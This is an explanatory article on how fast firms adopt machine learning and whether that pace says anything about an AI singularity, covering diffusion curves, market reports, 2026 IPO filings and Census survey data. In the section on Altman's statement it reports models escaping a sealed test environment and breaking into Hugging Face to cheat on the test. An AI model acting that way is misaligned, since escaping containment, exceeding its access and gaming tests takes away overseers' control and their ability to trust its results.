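# How fast firms adopt machine learning, and whether the delay shows that the AI singularity is not near

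## What do adoption, diffusion and the singularity mean?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to flag suspicious payments, shops use it to forecast demand, and many offices now use it to write and summarise text. Researchers often publish a new method years before ordinary firms depend on it, and some methods never reach those firms. Some market reports and scholars have linked this slow spread to the much larger claim that an AI "singularity", a runaway acceleration of machine intelligence or of the economy, is not close.

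Whether slow adoption of machine learning supports the claim that the singularity is not near depends a good deal on how "adoption" and "singularity" are defined. "Adoption" can mean that a company has one trial subscription or that it has reorganised itself around software. "Singularity" has at least three meanings, and slow adoption is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

### From a published method to reorganised work

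A language model reaches a law firm in stages. Researchers first publish a method, such as a general technique for building programs that predict and generate text. A law firm can do little with that directly. A company then builds an application on it, such as a tool that searches case law and drafts memos. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the first step invention and the second innovation. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, uses much the same example to explain their scheme.

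Adoption is a firm's first use of the tool, but studies differ in what they count as first use, and chatbots make their tests harder to apply. In *Technology Diffusion*, Stokey (2020) distinguishes technologies, which a producer adopts and its workforce then uses, from ideas, which belong to individuals. If a lawyer pastes a contract into a chatbot on a private account, the lawyer has adopted the chatbot, but it is not obvious that the firm has.

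Diffusion is the spread of the technology across firms and into their routine work. In the law firm, junior lawyers might stop doing the first pass of research, and partners might start charging by the job instead of by the hour. *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor set out their scheme, adds that a sufficiently disruptive technology may need new social norms and laws before it can spread this far.

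Researchers measure each stage differently. Narayanan's slide deck *AI as Normal Technology*, which accompanies the essay, lists benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for methods and "uplift studies" for products, which test whether professionals work better with the product than without it. Researchers use surveys to measure early adoption and economic indicators to measure the last stage. Success at one stage is weak evidence about the next. For example, a model can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering bar exam questions.

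An adoption lag is the time between a method's first publication and its use by a stated share of firms. Any figure for the lag has to include that share, because the first 5% of firms may adopt a method ten years before the typical firm does.

### The main families of method

"Machine learning" covers techniques of very different ages:

- Regression fits a weighted sum of inputs to an outcome, for example a borrower's income and debts to the chance of default.
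- A decision tree sorts cases through a series of simple questions, and gradient boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each new one to the errors that the earlier ones left.
- A support vector machine separates two classes of cases with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.
- Topic models organise a collection of documents by finding groups of words that tend to occur together.
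- Deep learning uses networks with many layers of simple units, which extract useful features from raw images, sound or text.
- Transformers are a deep-learning design that relates every word in a passage to the others, and they underlie most foundation models: large models that a developer trains once on broad data and that then serve for many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.
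- Agents are systems in which a foundation model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

All of these are methods, whereas a fraud detector is an application. Its buyer may not know whether it uses regression, boosted trees or a deep network. Often it uses regression, the oldest of these. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications that use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment. They report in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most relied on simple models, mainly regression, with a small set of hand-picked inputs. Few used random forests, which average many decision trees, and none used transformers. Wrong predictions in these fields can do serious harm, so the pattern may not hold in marketing or software.

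### The S-shaped curve

A graph of the share of potential users who have adopted a technology over time usually looks like a stretched S. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, gives the example of electric motors in American manufacturing. In 1898 they supplied about 4% of the industry's horsepower. The share climbed smoothly until about 1940 and levelled off at around 90%, presumably because other motors suited some specialised uses better.

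Economists commonly describe such a curve with the logistic function:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of firms that use the technology at time t, and exp is the exponential function. K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops. The rate r is the speed of the spread, measured per year if t is in years. The midpoint t0 is the date when the share reaches half of K and grows fastest.

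The time the curve takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling depends only on r. Setting s(t) = 0.1K gives exp(−r(t − t0)) = 9, so the curve reaches 10% of the ceiling at t0 − (ln 9)/r, where ln is the natural logarithm. Similarly, it reaches 90% at t0 + (ln 9)/r. The gap is 2(ln 9)/r, or about 4.39/r, which is almost nine years when r is 0.5 per year.

Adoption speeds vary widely. According to Hall's figures, the clothes washer took over 40 years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while the video recorder took less than 10. If adoption follows a logistic curve that levels off when every household has the product, this rise takes about 2.2/r years, so r was below 0.055 for the washer and above 0.22 for the recorder.

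Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to American farmers' use of hybrid seed and summarized the differences between regions by an origin, a slope and a ceiling. According to Stokey, the data covered 132 districts in 31 states, and the curves fitted closely everywhere. Griliches dated each district's origin to the year hybrids reached 10% of its corn acreage, which was 1935 in parts of Iowa and Illinois but 1949 in parts of Alabama. Part of this delay came from suppliers, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region and seed companies went first to the densest markets. Any adoption lag measured from a method's publication also includes both the time suppliers take to produce something usable and the time users take to accept it. Griliches (1960) later reported similar curves for farm machinery and for doctors' use of new drugs.

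Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study, which Stokey also reviews, is the classic work on adoption by industrial firms. It followed twelve innovations among the larger firms in coal, steel, brewing and railways. The time it took for half of the firms to adopt an innovation averaged 7.8 years and ranged from 0.9 to 15 years.

Hall explains that the S-curve can arise in two ways. In one, users differ in how much they stand to gain, so as the price falls the technology becomes worthwhile first for a few, then for the large middle group, then for the rest. In the other, users may all stand to gain equally, but they hear about the technology from one another, so it spreads like an infection until few non-users remain. Both accounts assume that adopters rarely go back. Hall thinks this is usually true of equipment, because the buyer cannot recover the cost, but less true of business practices, which sometimes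 go in and out of fashion. A software subscription that a firm can cancel next month probably falls somewhere in between.

While s is far below K, the formula is almost a pure exponential, so fast early growth is weak evidence of where adoption will level off. A technology that will stop at 20% of firms produces nearly the same early figures as one that will reach all of them with a midpoint 1.6/r years later.

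### Breadth and depth of use

Breadth of use is the share of firms that use AI at all, and depth is how much of their work depends on it. A count of users measures only breadth. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) makes a similar distinction for countries, using data on 25 major technologies in 139 of them. If telephones come late to a country, its curve of telephone use over time shifts to the right. If they come on time but the country installs few lines for the size of its economy, the curve shifts down.

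Comin and Mestieri estimated an average lag of 42 years, and found that non-Western countries used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, the lags of poor and rich countries converged while the gap in intensity widened. So a technology can reach nearly every country and still be used far more in some than in others. Firms within one country may behave differently, but among individuals, generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) has shown a similar gap between how many people use it and how much they use it. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

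### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value goes to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes this recollection and comments that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

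The intelligence explosion is a more specific idea from the statistician I. J. Good. In a passage that Vinge reproduces, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called the event "the Singularity" and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. A recent version, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), replaces Good's single machine with a workforce of AI systems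 that adds to the labour available for AI research. That labour produces better AI, which adds more labour.

Vinge wrote that without superhuman intelligence, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also expected ideas to spread faster and faster as the Singularity approached. He thought the time a new idea needed to reach the wider culture had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. On this view, slow diffusion would be at least a mild sign that the Singularity is some way off. But Vinge was describing ideas in the culture, which are much easier to take up than new tools in a firm.

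A growth singularity concerns economic output. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* describes it as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* more precisely distinguishes two types of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* uses the same labels.

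A single equation shows where the border lies. Let A be the level of technology, and let its increase per unit of time be

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

where φ (phi) measures how far existing technology helps or hinders further discovery. If φ is zero, A grows at a constant percentage rate, as in an ordinary growing economy. If φ is negative, new ideas get harder to find and growth slows. If φ is positive, each advance speeds up the next by more than enough to keep the percentage rate constant, and A passes every finite value by the date 1/(φA0^φ), where A0 is the starting level. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result is best read as a description of the run-up, before some limit that the equation leaves out takes hold.

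An intelligence explosion can happen without a growth singularity. Aghion and colleagues split all work into cognitive and physical tasks and suppose that AI improves itself without limit at the cognitive ones. If production also requires the physical tasks, those tasks limit output unless the new intelligence finds ways to raise physical productivity just as dramatically. As a caution, they note that machine calculation has become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. The reverse is also possible, since in another of their models output explodes even though machines do only part of the work and nothing like Good's machine ever appears.

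The third sense is looser. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil uses the term for a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge, with most "human" intelligence becoming non-biological. He also places the present near the "knee" of an exponential curve, where it turns from nearly flat to nearly vertical. (An exponential curve has no such point, because the apparent bend moves when the scale of the axes changes.) In everyday use, the term now means only that machines overtake people. This meaning is hard to test against any data because it specifies no mechanism or threshold.

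Each sense of "singularity" needs different evidence. Evidence on how many firms use AI, how long methods take to reach them, how deeply they rely on those methods and why they delay bears most directly on a growth singularity, since output can accelerate only where people use the technology. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies while most other firms had hardly changed, so evidence that it is near or far has to come mainly from AI research. Whether slow adoption shows that the singularity is distant therefore has to be tested separately for growth and for the intelligence explosion. A market report that calls the singularity distant without defining it is best read in the loose sense.

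Slow adoption does not mean that the technology is weak. In late 2026 AI systems write working software, prove theorems and do part of the work of AI research. AI companies report that these systems speed up their own research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that some version of the self-improvement loop is already running. The chapter by Aghion and colleagues provides a small example of what AI can do. On an annotated copy, Charles Jones notes that the last step is wrong in one of the proofs, for the model in which machines do only part of the work. The economist Philip Trammell spotted the error and supplied a correct proof. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, now an old model, supplied another, which Jones calls elegant.

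## What have market reports said about AI adoption and the singularity?

Companies that publish AI market reports usually have something to sell to their readers. Readers can check the adoption figures against other surveys, but the remarks about the singularity are much harder to check and often lead up to advice to buy or invest.

### Naimat's scan of the business web

In 2016 the technical publisher O'Reilly released Aman Naimat's *The New Artificial Intelligence Market*, an attempt to count the companies that were using or building AI. Naimat's team used a machine-learning model developed at his company, Spiderbook, to analyze press releases, job postings, patents, blogs, tweets and licensed databases covering almost 500,000 companies worldwide. From these the team built a network showing which companies did business together, which products they used and what skills their employees had.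 The team then applied machine learning to the network to estimate how much each company was investing in AI and how far along it was.

Naimat found only about 1,500 companies in North America doing anything with AI, which he estimated was less than 1% of medium and large companies. Outside software and IT, he found just a few dozen in each industry, and they tended to be the leaders of their fields. He wasn't sure why, but suggested that they might be nervous about losing their position or might have the money to try any new idea.

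The scan could overcount or undercount AI adoption. Naimat did not check whether what companies called AI was AI, which would push the count up. But the scan would probably miss a bank that scored loans with regression and never publicly described this as AI. Naimat still wrote that "we are at the cusp of mass adoption of AI", although he also wrote that the report did not claim to predict AI's future.

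He discussed more advanced AI in only one short, cautious passage. He defined "generalized AI" as a system that can reason about the world and solve general problems at a human level or better, and he thought most available technology was still far from it. He complained that many products sold as AI did little more than count words, and that the systems of Google's DeepMind were "still just playing games". He accepted that some narrow systems could match a skilled person, and one of his examples was Spiderbook's own engine for listing sales prospects.

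The word "singularity" appears once, as a joke. Naimat noticed that companies adopting AI were even more concentrated in a few places than technology companies in general, and added, "Perhaps we can all guess where the singularity will arise."

Naimat also remarked that a series of algorithms had come into fashion over the previous decade, and that some had stuck but "most fade out". In 2016 the fashionable method was deep learning. Earlier favourites included support vector machines and latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model. He gave no figures for the fading, and a method can lose its glamour long before firms stop using it. (O'Reilly's later surveys, such as the one that Maguire (2020), in *The Annual Artificial Intelligence Adoption Report*, summarizes, asked organisations directly about their methods.)

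Naimat reported low adoption but expected it to take off. He also thought that most algorithms would not last and that general AI was far away. He reached each of these conclusions separately. He thought general AI was distant because the systems of 2016 could not reason about the world, not because he had counted few adopters.

### A thesis in pieces

No market report seems to argue outright that firms' slow adoption of AI shows the singularity is not near. Different reports each contain part of that argument, and readers have to combine the parts themselves.

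Perhaps the closest is *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026), which appeared in July on the website of the management writer and consultant Gary Hamel. It predicts that AI will have an effect on the scale of the internet or smartphones. But it concludes that the evidence either fails to support or contradicts the boldest claims, including the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at practically all mental work) is imminent. If AGI is not imminent, presumably neither is Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would have to surpass people at everything. But a lack of good evidence that AGI is imminent is a weaker finding than good evidence that it is not.

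Technology analysts supply the other half of the thesis, that firms take up AI quickly but spread its use slowly. Futurum's *AI Isn't Coming For Your Job Yet and Maybe Never Will* (2026) describes adoption as "racing" while the measured productivity gain is only about 1%. Another research firm, IDC (2026), found in June that most companies had not got much beyond isolated deployments, and projected that nearly half of AI-driven digital use cases would miss their financial targets that year.

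However, Futurum's analysts think adoption is now limited by integration and procurement rather than by the technology, and that many vendors' products can already do more than most buyers are ready to use. IDC's analysts likewise describe "an adoption enablement problem" at a time when the technology is advancing faster than ever before in business computing. If they are right, adoption is slow because of buyers, which doesn't imply that progress in AI will be slow. Both firms sell research and advice on technology, so they benefit from finding that buyers need help, but that doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

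### A distant singularity as a reason to buy

When market writers do mention the singularity, they often use it to make present products look practical. A clear example is Deloitte's *Time to move*, an undated essay whose contents place it in late 2016. Deloitte equates the Singularity with machines that beat people at every kind of thinking, and says it is unclear "when or if" AI, which it calls "cognitive technology", will get there. The next sentence turns to the dramatic benefits that Deloitte says businesses already enjoy, and the essay as a whole urges them to "move rapidly from interest to adoption".

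Deloitte does not claim here that the singularity is far off. It sets the question aside so that an executive who finds talk of "robot overlords" silly can still take the products seriously. Deloitte also advises companies on this technology, and the essay refers to the leading firms that it consults for. (Naimat's list of the fifteen companies investing most in AI includes Deloitte.)

The essay also shows how much an adoption figure depends on who answers. Deloitte cites a 2016 survey of 450 American executives at companies with revenues above $1 billion, 38% of whom agreed that their companies were investing in cognitive computing or AI. Naimat found less than 1% in the same year. The survey covered only very large companies and relied on executives' answers, while Naimat also included medium-sized companies and required public evidence.

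A preference for practical uses of AI was still common ten years later. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide AI spending to reach $2.59 trillion in 2026, 47% more than the year before. But its analysts saw chief information officers turning from stories of sweeping transformation to smaller projects with measurable value, according to Brandt's article *Gartner*.

### A near singularity as a reason to invest

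Other market writers claim the opposite to create urgency. In March 2026, Morgan Stanley told clients that a transformative leap in AI was coming in the first half of the year and that most of the world wasn't ready. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026*, reports that the bank based this on the unprecedented computing power that American AI companies had accumulated. Its researchers cited Elon Musk's belief that training a language model with ten times the computing power would double its "intelligence". They also cited Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, who suggested that AI might begin to upgrade itself repeatedly, without people, as early as the first half of 2027, which would start an intelligence explosion.

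Morgan Stanley also projected that American data centres would lack 9 to 18 gigawatts of power through 2028, and described developers converting Bitcoin mines, installing gas turbines and signing 15-year leases at yields of 15%. Its argument barely addresses how fast firms adopt AI. The bank expected AI tools to replicate human work at a fraction of the cost, and said executives were already cutting jobs as a result.

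SpaceX, which Musk runs, had bought xAI in February 2026. On June 1, less than three months after the bank's warning, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) named Morgan Stanley as one of the banks managing its public share offering. Musk and Ba were therefore not independent sources, though this does not show that the forecast was insincere. The forecast is also difficult to score because "transformative leap" has no defined threshold.

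Fund managers make milder versions of the same case. Polar Capital Technology Trust's *AI's staggering acceleration* predicts that people will remember 2026 as the year AI "became an inevitability", though it acknowledges that investment could slow if progress in AI models stalled.

Market reports can also create urgency without taking any view of the singularity. ABI Research, in an older forecast that almost a million businesses would adopt AI by 2022, warned that companies ignoring AI entirely would quickly be at a disadvantage. Deloitte gave similar advice while calling the singularity uncertain, and Morgan Stanley did so while calling a leap imminent. The advice probably doesn't depend much on what each firm believes about the singularity.

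### Bank research and stock-market filings in 2026

Most bank research of 2026 is about whether AI will repay the money investors have put into it. Dubach's *Every Bulge Bracket Bank Agrees on AI* reviewed twelve reports by large banks on the outlook for the year. All of them treated AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the railways, and none seriously considered that it might be useful in places but disappointing overall. UBS came closest to discussing the singularity. It noted that the length of the tasks AI can complete had been doubling every seven months, referred to a trajectory toward AGI, and then went straight to the implications for investors. Dubach found it strange that the bank attached no extra risk to that trajectory.

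Dubach also lists what each bank stands to gain. For example, Goldman Sachs earns fees on the data-centre and energy deals it describes, and Barclays lends to energy projects. None of the twelve reports advised investors to cut their exposure to AI substantially. The cover of SpaceX's June filing lists all of the ten banks he names except HSBC as managers of the share sale.

Some bank research was gloomier. DigiconAsia's *Bank researchers pronounce 2026 “will be toughest year for AI”* (2026) covers a January report from Deutsche Bank, whose analysts thought the era of unchecked optimism was ending. The Finanser's *Is AI all it’s cracked up to be?* (2026) reports that the bank found the benefits of AI far more visible to Silicon Valley than to the average chief executive. Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) calls adoption by companies critical, because most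 consumers use free versions. In July Elsie Peng of Goldman compared AI with the computing revolution, whose effects on productivity she had studied. Fortune (2026), reporting on her note, called current AI adoption "kind of begrudging". These analysts treat slow adoption as a threat to revenue and draw no conclusion from it about the singularity.

Stock-market filings contain more ambitious claims. SpaceX told investors that the convergence of its businesses would enable an "unprecedented expansion in the global economy, leading to an age of abundance". It also set a goal of reaching "Kardashev Type II status", meaning a civilization that uses all the energy its star puts out. This resembles a growth singularity, though it has no equation or date. According to *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets* (2026), the company put its potential market at $28.5 trillion, of which $22.7 trillion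 would come from business applications of AI. Fortune (2026) notes that the total is roughly the annual output of the United States and that such estimates are notoriously optimistic. The $22.7 trillion is about 7,000 times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, which includes the social network X, so the company's promise depends on other firms adopting AI on an enormous scale.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, filed its own prospectus on October 26, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI build better AI. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The company evidently does not think a self-improvement loop is remote, since it is staking its business on one.

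Anthropic's prospectus also lists self-improvement as a danger. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) includes it among the hazards in nine safety clauses, six of which concern the AI itself. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic admits that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, considers the prospectus's risk warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings, while Mowshowitz thinks the company plays the danger down quite a lot.

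Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their risks, and lawyers have good reason to include remote ones, so the warnings are weaker evidence of what Anthropic expects than its business plan is. Adoption is also among the listed risks. Mills notes that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, while its customers can cut their usage relatively quickly. At the time of the filing, they were increasing it. Huxiu puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about fourteen times the figure for a year earlier.

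Nine days before the filing, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told economists and bankers at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok that "the singularity is here," according to the text of his lecture in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He meant that AI was beginning to speed up science and technology so much that people would struggle to keep up, and he cited AI's contributions to mathematics, drug design and the running of laboratory equipment. IMF staff were more cautious about the economy. They wrote in a note that infrastructure and adoption will shape the gains, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026), which covers both the note and the lecture.

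The timing made some observers suspicious. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) summarizes an article that placed Clark's lecture next to the prospectus and called the company's messaging a master class in "narrative capture". In June, Clark and a colleague had warned in an essay that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and Fortune (2026) remarked that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Parekh (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the offering, with twenty other banks. The shares sold in November for $83 each, above the planned range. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, calls the offering the largest of its kind ever. Clark has an obvious interest in people believing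 him, but he also has access to unreleased systems that most of his critics lack, so his interest is a reason to check his evidence rather than ignore it.

### The dispute over Altman's statement

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made much the same announcement in July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast Relentless. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on the test. Musk soon agreed that the singularity had arrived.

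Altman did not define "singularity", and journalists explained it differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described it as the point at which AI surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, described it as the point at which AI can improve itself. These are different events, and either could come first.

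Altman seems to expect a gradual singularity. Fortune (2025) interpreted his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" as putting him among those who expect AI self-improvement to take off slowly. On that view, daily life can look normal while the change is under way. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that each new ability could then count as another sign that the singularity has begun, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence against it.

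The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, replied with a list of possible definitions. In Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he goes through them and finds that the world meets none:

- There is no age of abundance.
- Technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off. A person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a physical firewall would have prevented it.
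- People have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil expected.
- Nothing resembles Good's ultraintelligent machine. Of ten tasks that Marcus thinks an AI as good as the best humans should manage, he counts no more than two that existing systems can do.

The last point is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, but Marcus has a stake in the count because the ten tasks come from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The count also dates from July, and AI has advanced since then. Marcus thinks superintelligence will probably arrive someday, though most likely not this decade.

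Marcus also argues that if the singularity had come, employers would not be quietly hiring people again after boasting of replacing staff with AI, as some have done. Of the arguments in the dispute, this is the closest to the thesis that slow adoption shows the singularity is distant. It has some force against the idea that machines already do every job better and more cheaply than people. But the newspaper report he quotes attributes the rehiring to costs as well as the technology's limitations, and a company can misjudge how to use a tool that works. The rehiring also provides very little evidence about whether AI is speeding up research inside OpenAI.

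In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney (2026) do not discuss adoption. They take Vinge's definition of the singularity and find two conditions in it: machine intelligence repeatedly improves itself, and it exceeds human intelligence. On the first, they point out that a language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change while the model runs. The models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. AI helps to write code and generate training data, but always within a process that people start.

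The fixed parameters are a weaker objection than they might seem, because Good's machine only had to design a better machine, and a model with fixed parameters could in principle do that without rewriting itself. The human role in the process is a better objection, but how strong it is depends on how much of the work people still do, which Riemer and Peter do not measure.

On the second condition, they argue that "surpass" makes no sense because there is no single scale of intelligence. AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. This counts against any simple claim that machines have overtaken humanity. But an intelligence explosion only requires AI to be good at AI research, and such an AI could still be worse than children at other tasks.

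Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a firm that advises IT departments, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, which had not happened. He recommended focusing on deploying AI with the right governance. Deloitte had made a similar shift from the singularity to practical matters ten years earlier.

### How two old forecasts fared

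Forecasts of adoption are easier to score than forecasts of the singularity, but only after someone has settled what adoption means.

In 2018 HFS Research surveyed people in charge of data science at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the largest public companies. WRAL TechWire reports that 52% of them believed machine learning would be a core technology within two years. Only 8% had a centralised machine-learning function at the time, and most companies were running just a few projects. HFS produced the study with Infinia ML, which sells machine-learning services and announced the study under the heading *Enterprises Expect a Two-Year Timeframe For Machine Learning to Go Mainstream*. If the majority was right, a typical large company should have relied on machine learning by 2020.

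Cognilytica, a firm that sells research on AI, made a more definite forecast in 2020. It expected 40% of enterprises to have deployed AI in some form by 2025, up from 12%, according to Horwitz (2020), in *Enterprise AI Adoption Gathers Steam*. It also expected 54% to use robotic process automation, software that carries out routine digital tasks, and 52% to use conversational systems such as chatbots. Cognilytica counts both as AI, so the share using any AI should have been at least 54% rather than 40%. Presumably the percentages refer to different groups of respondents.

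Several later figures can serve as a test. Software Strategies Blog's *2021 State Of The Machine Learning Market* reports a survey by Dresner Advisory Services in which 59% of large enterprises were deploying data science and machine learning. S&P Global (2025) found that 60% of the organisations it surveyed were implementing generative AI in 2025. InvestmentNews' *AI hype outpaces reality as adoption, trust and bias gaps persist* gives much lower numbers from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI use every two weeks. Dubach takes one low and one high figure from the same report by the bank Santander.

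| Forecast | Measure of adoption | Share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFS: core technology by 2020 | Enterprises with AI deployed, 2020 (Horwitz) | 12% | Wrong |
| HFS: core technology by 2020 | Large enterprises deploying data science and machine learning, 2021 (Software Strategies Blog) | 59% | Right, on a generous reading |
| Cognilytica: 40% by 2025 | US businesses using AI to produce goods or services, 2025 (InvestmentNews) | 11.2% | Far too high |
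| Cognilytica: 40% by 2025 | US companies using AI to produce goods or services, as cited by Santander (Dubach) | About 10% | Far too high |
| Cognilytica: 40% by 2025 | Surveyed organisations implementing generative AI, 2025 (S&P Global) | 60% | Too low |
| Cognilytica: 40% by 2025 | Companies using AI in at least one function, as cited by Santander (Dubach) | 78% | Too low |

The evidence for the HFS forecast is weaker than the table suggests. A company can deploy machine learning without making it core to anything, so even the 59% shows only that the forecast might have been right. Dresner also counted data science together with machine learning, and ran its survey a year after the forecast's deadline.

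In Cognilytica's case, much of the disagreement comes from who answers the survey and what counts as adoption. The Census Bureau includes small businesses, which are most American firms and mostly don't use AI, and it asks about using AI to produce goods or services. The surveys with high numbers count firms as adopters if they use AI in any one function or have a project still under way. Naimat's claim of a "cusp of mass adoption" looks premature by the Census measure, which was only 3.9% in 2023, seven years after he wrote.

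Cognilytica also expected robotic process automation to lead in 2025, but generative AI, which hardly any company used in 2020, had overtaken older kinds of AI in S&P Global's survey.

However, Cognilytica and the Census Bureau were almost certainly measuring different things, because Cognilytica's starting point of 12% in 2020 was already three times what the Census Bureau found in 2023. It may be fairer to compare growth. Cognilytica expected adoption to multiply by 3.3 in five years, or about 27% a year. The Census share multiplied by 2.9 in the two years from 2023 to 2025, or about 69% a year. Adoption in the Census data therefore grew more than twice as fast as Cognilytica had predicted, even though its level was far below the forecast.

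## How many firms use AI, and how fast is the share rising?

In the autumn of 2026, about a quarter of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Other estimates from the same year are more than twice as high, and one is close to 90%. But most of the comparable series are rising at nearly the same rate, which is fast compared with earlier technologies.

### The Census Bureau's survey

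The BTOS is the closest thing to an official American count of firms that use AI. According to the US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year. It leaves out businesses without employees, farms and a few other groups, such as religious organisations. It divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm receives the questions every twelve weeks.

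Firms don't have to answer, and most don't. In late 2025, each survey received about 20,000 responses, or one for every ten firms invited (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note). The Bureau gives extra weight to firms in the states, sectors and size groups that respond less often. This doesn't help if, among dental practices of the same size in the same state, those that like new software are also more likely to answer online questionnaires.

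In September 2023, the survey began asking whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 3.7% of firms said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025. A government shutdown then stopped the survey for six weeks. When it resumed on November 17, 2025, it asked about AI in "any of its business functions" instead, and 17.3% of firms said yes. By the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, the share had reached 24.6%.

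The last two figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's regularly updated copy of the Bureau's results. Kent Applied dates each survey by the two weeks the questions cover, while the Bureau sometimes uses the two weeks in which it collected the answers, as in the US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). So Kent Applied's 19.8% for April 19 and the Bureau's 19.8% for May 3 are the same result.

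According to Allen, 10% or 11% of respondents in late 2025 didn't know whether their firm used AI. The Bureau includes them in the total, and leaving them out would raise the share of firms using AI in that period from 18% to about 20%.

### Two changes of wording

When the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, measured adoption nearly doubled, although firms had presumably changed very little in six weeks. The Bureau had good reasons for the change. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the spending platform Ramp, quotes the Bureau's account of its test interviews in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some people skipped the old question because they didn't think of their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned that they used AI for hiring or accounting.

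Allen calculates that the jump was 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services, such as law and consulting. Presumably manufacturers use AI mainly in office work, which they clearly distinguish from "producing goods", whereas office work is how law firms produce their services.

Allen explains that the Bureau framed the old question narrowly to capture significant use, while the new one also counts a shop owner who only uses a chatbot to draft emails. Kharazian thinks critics are wrong to call such uses weak, because a massive share of American work happens in the back office. His complaint that the official rate "refused to budge" before the change is less convincing. The rate was low, but Allen finds that it grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

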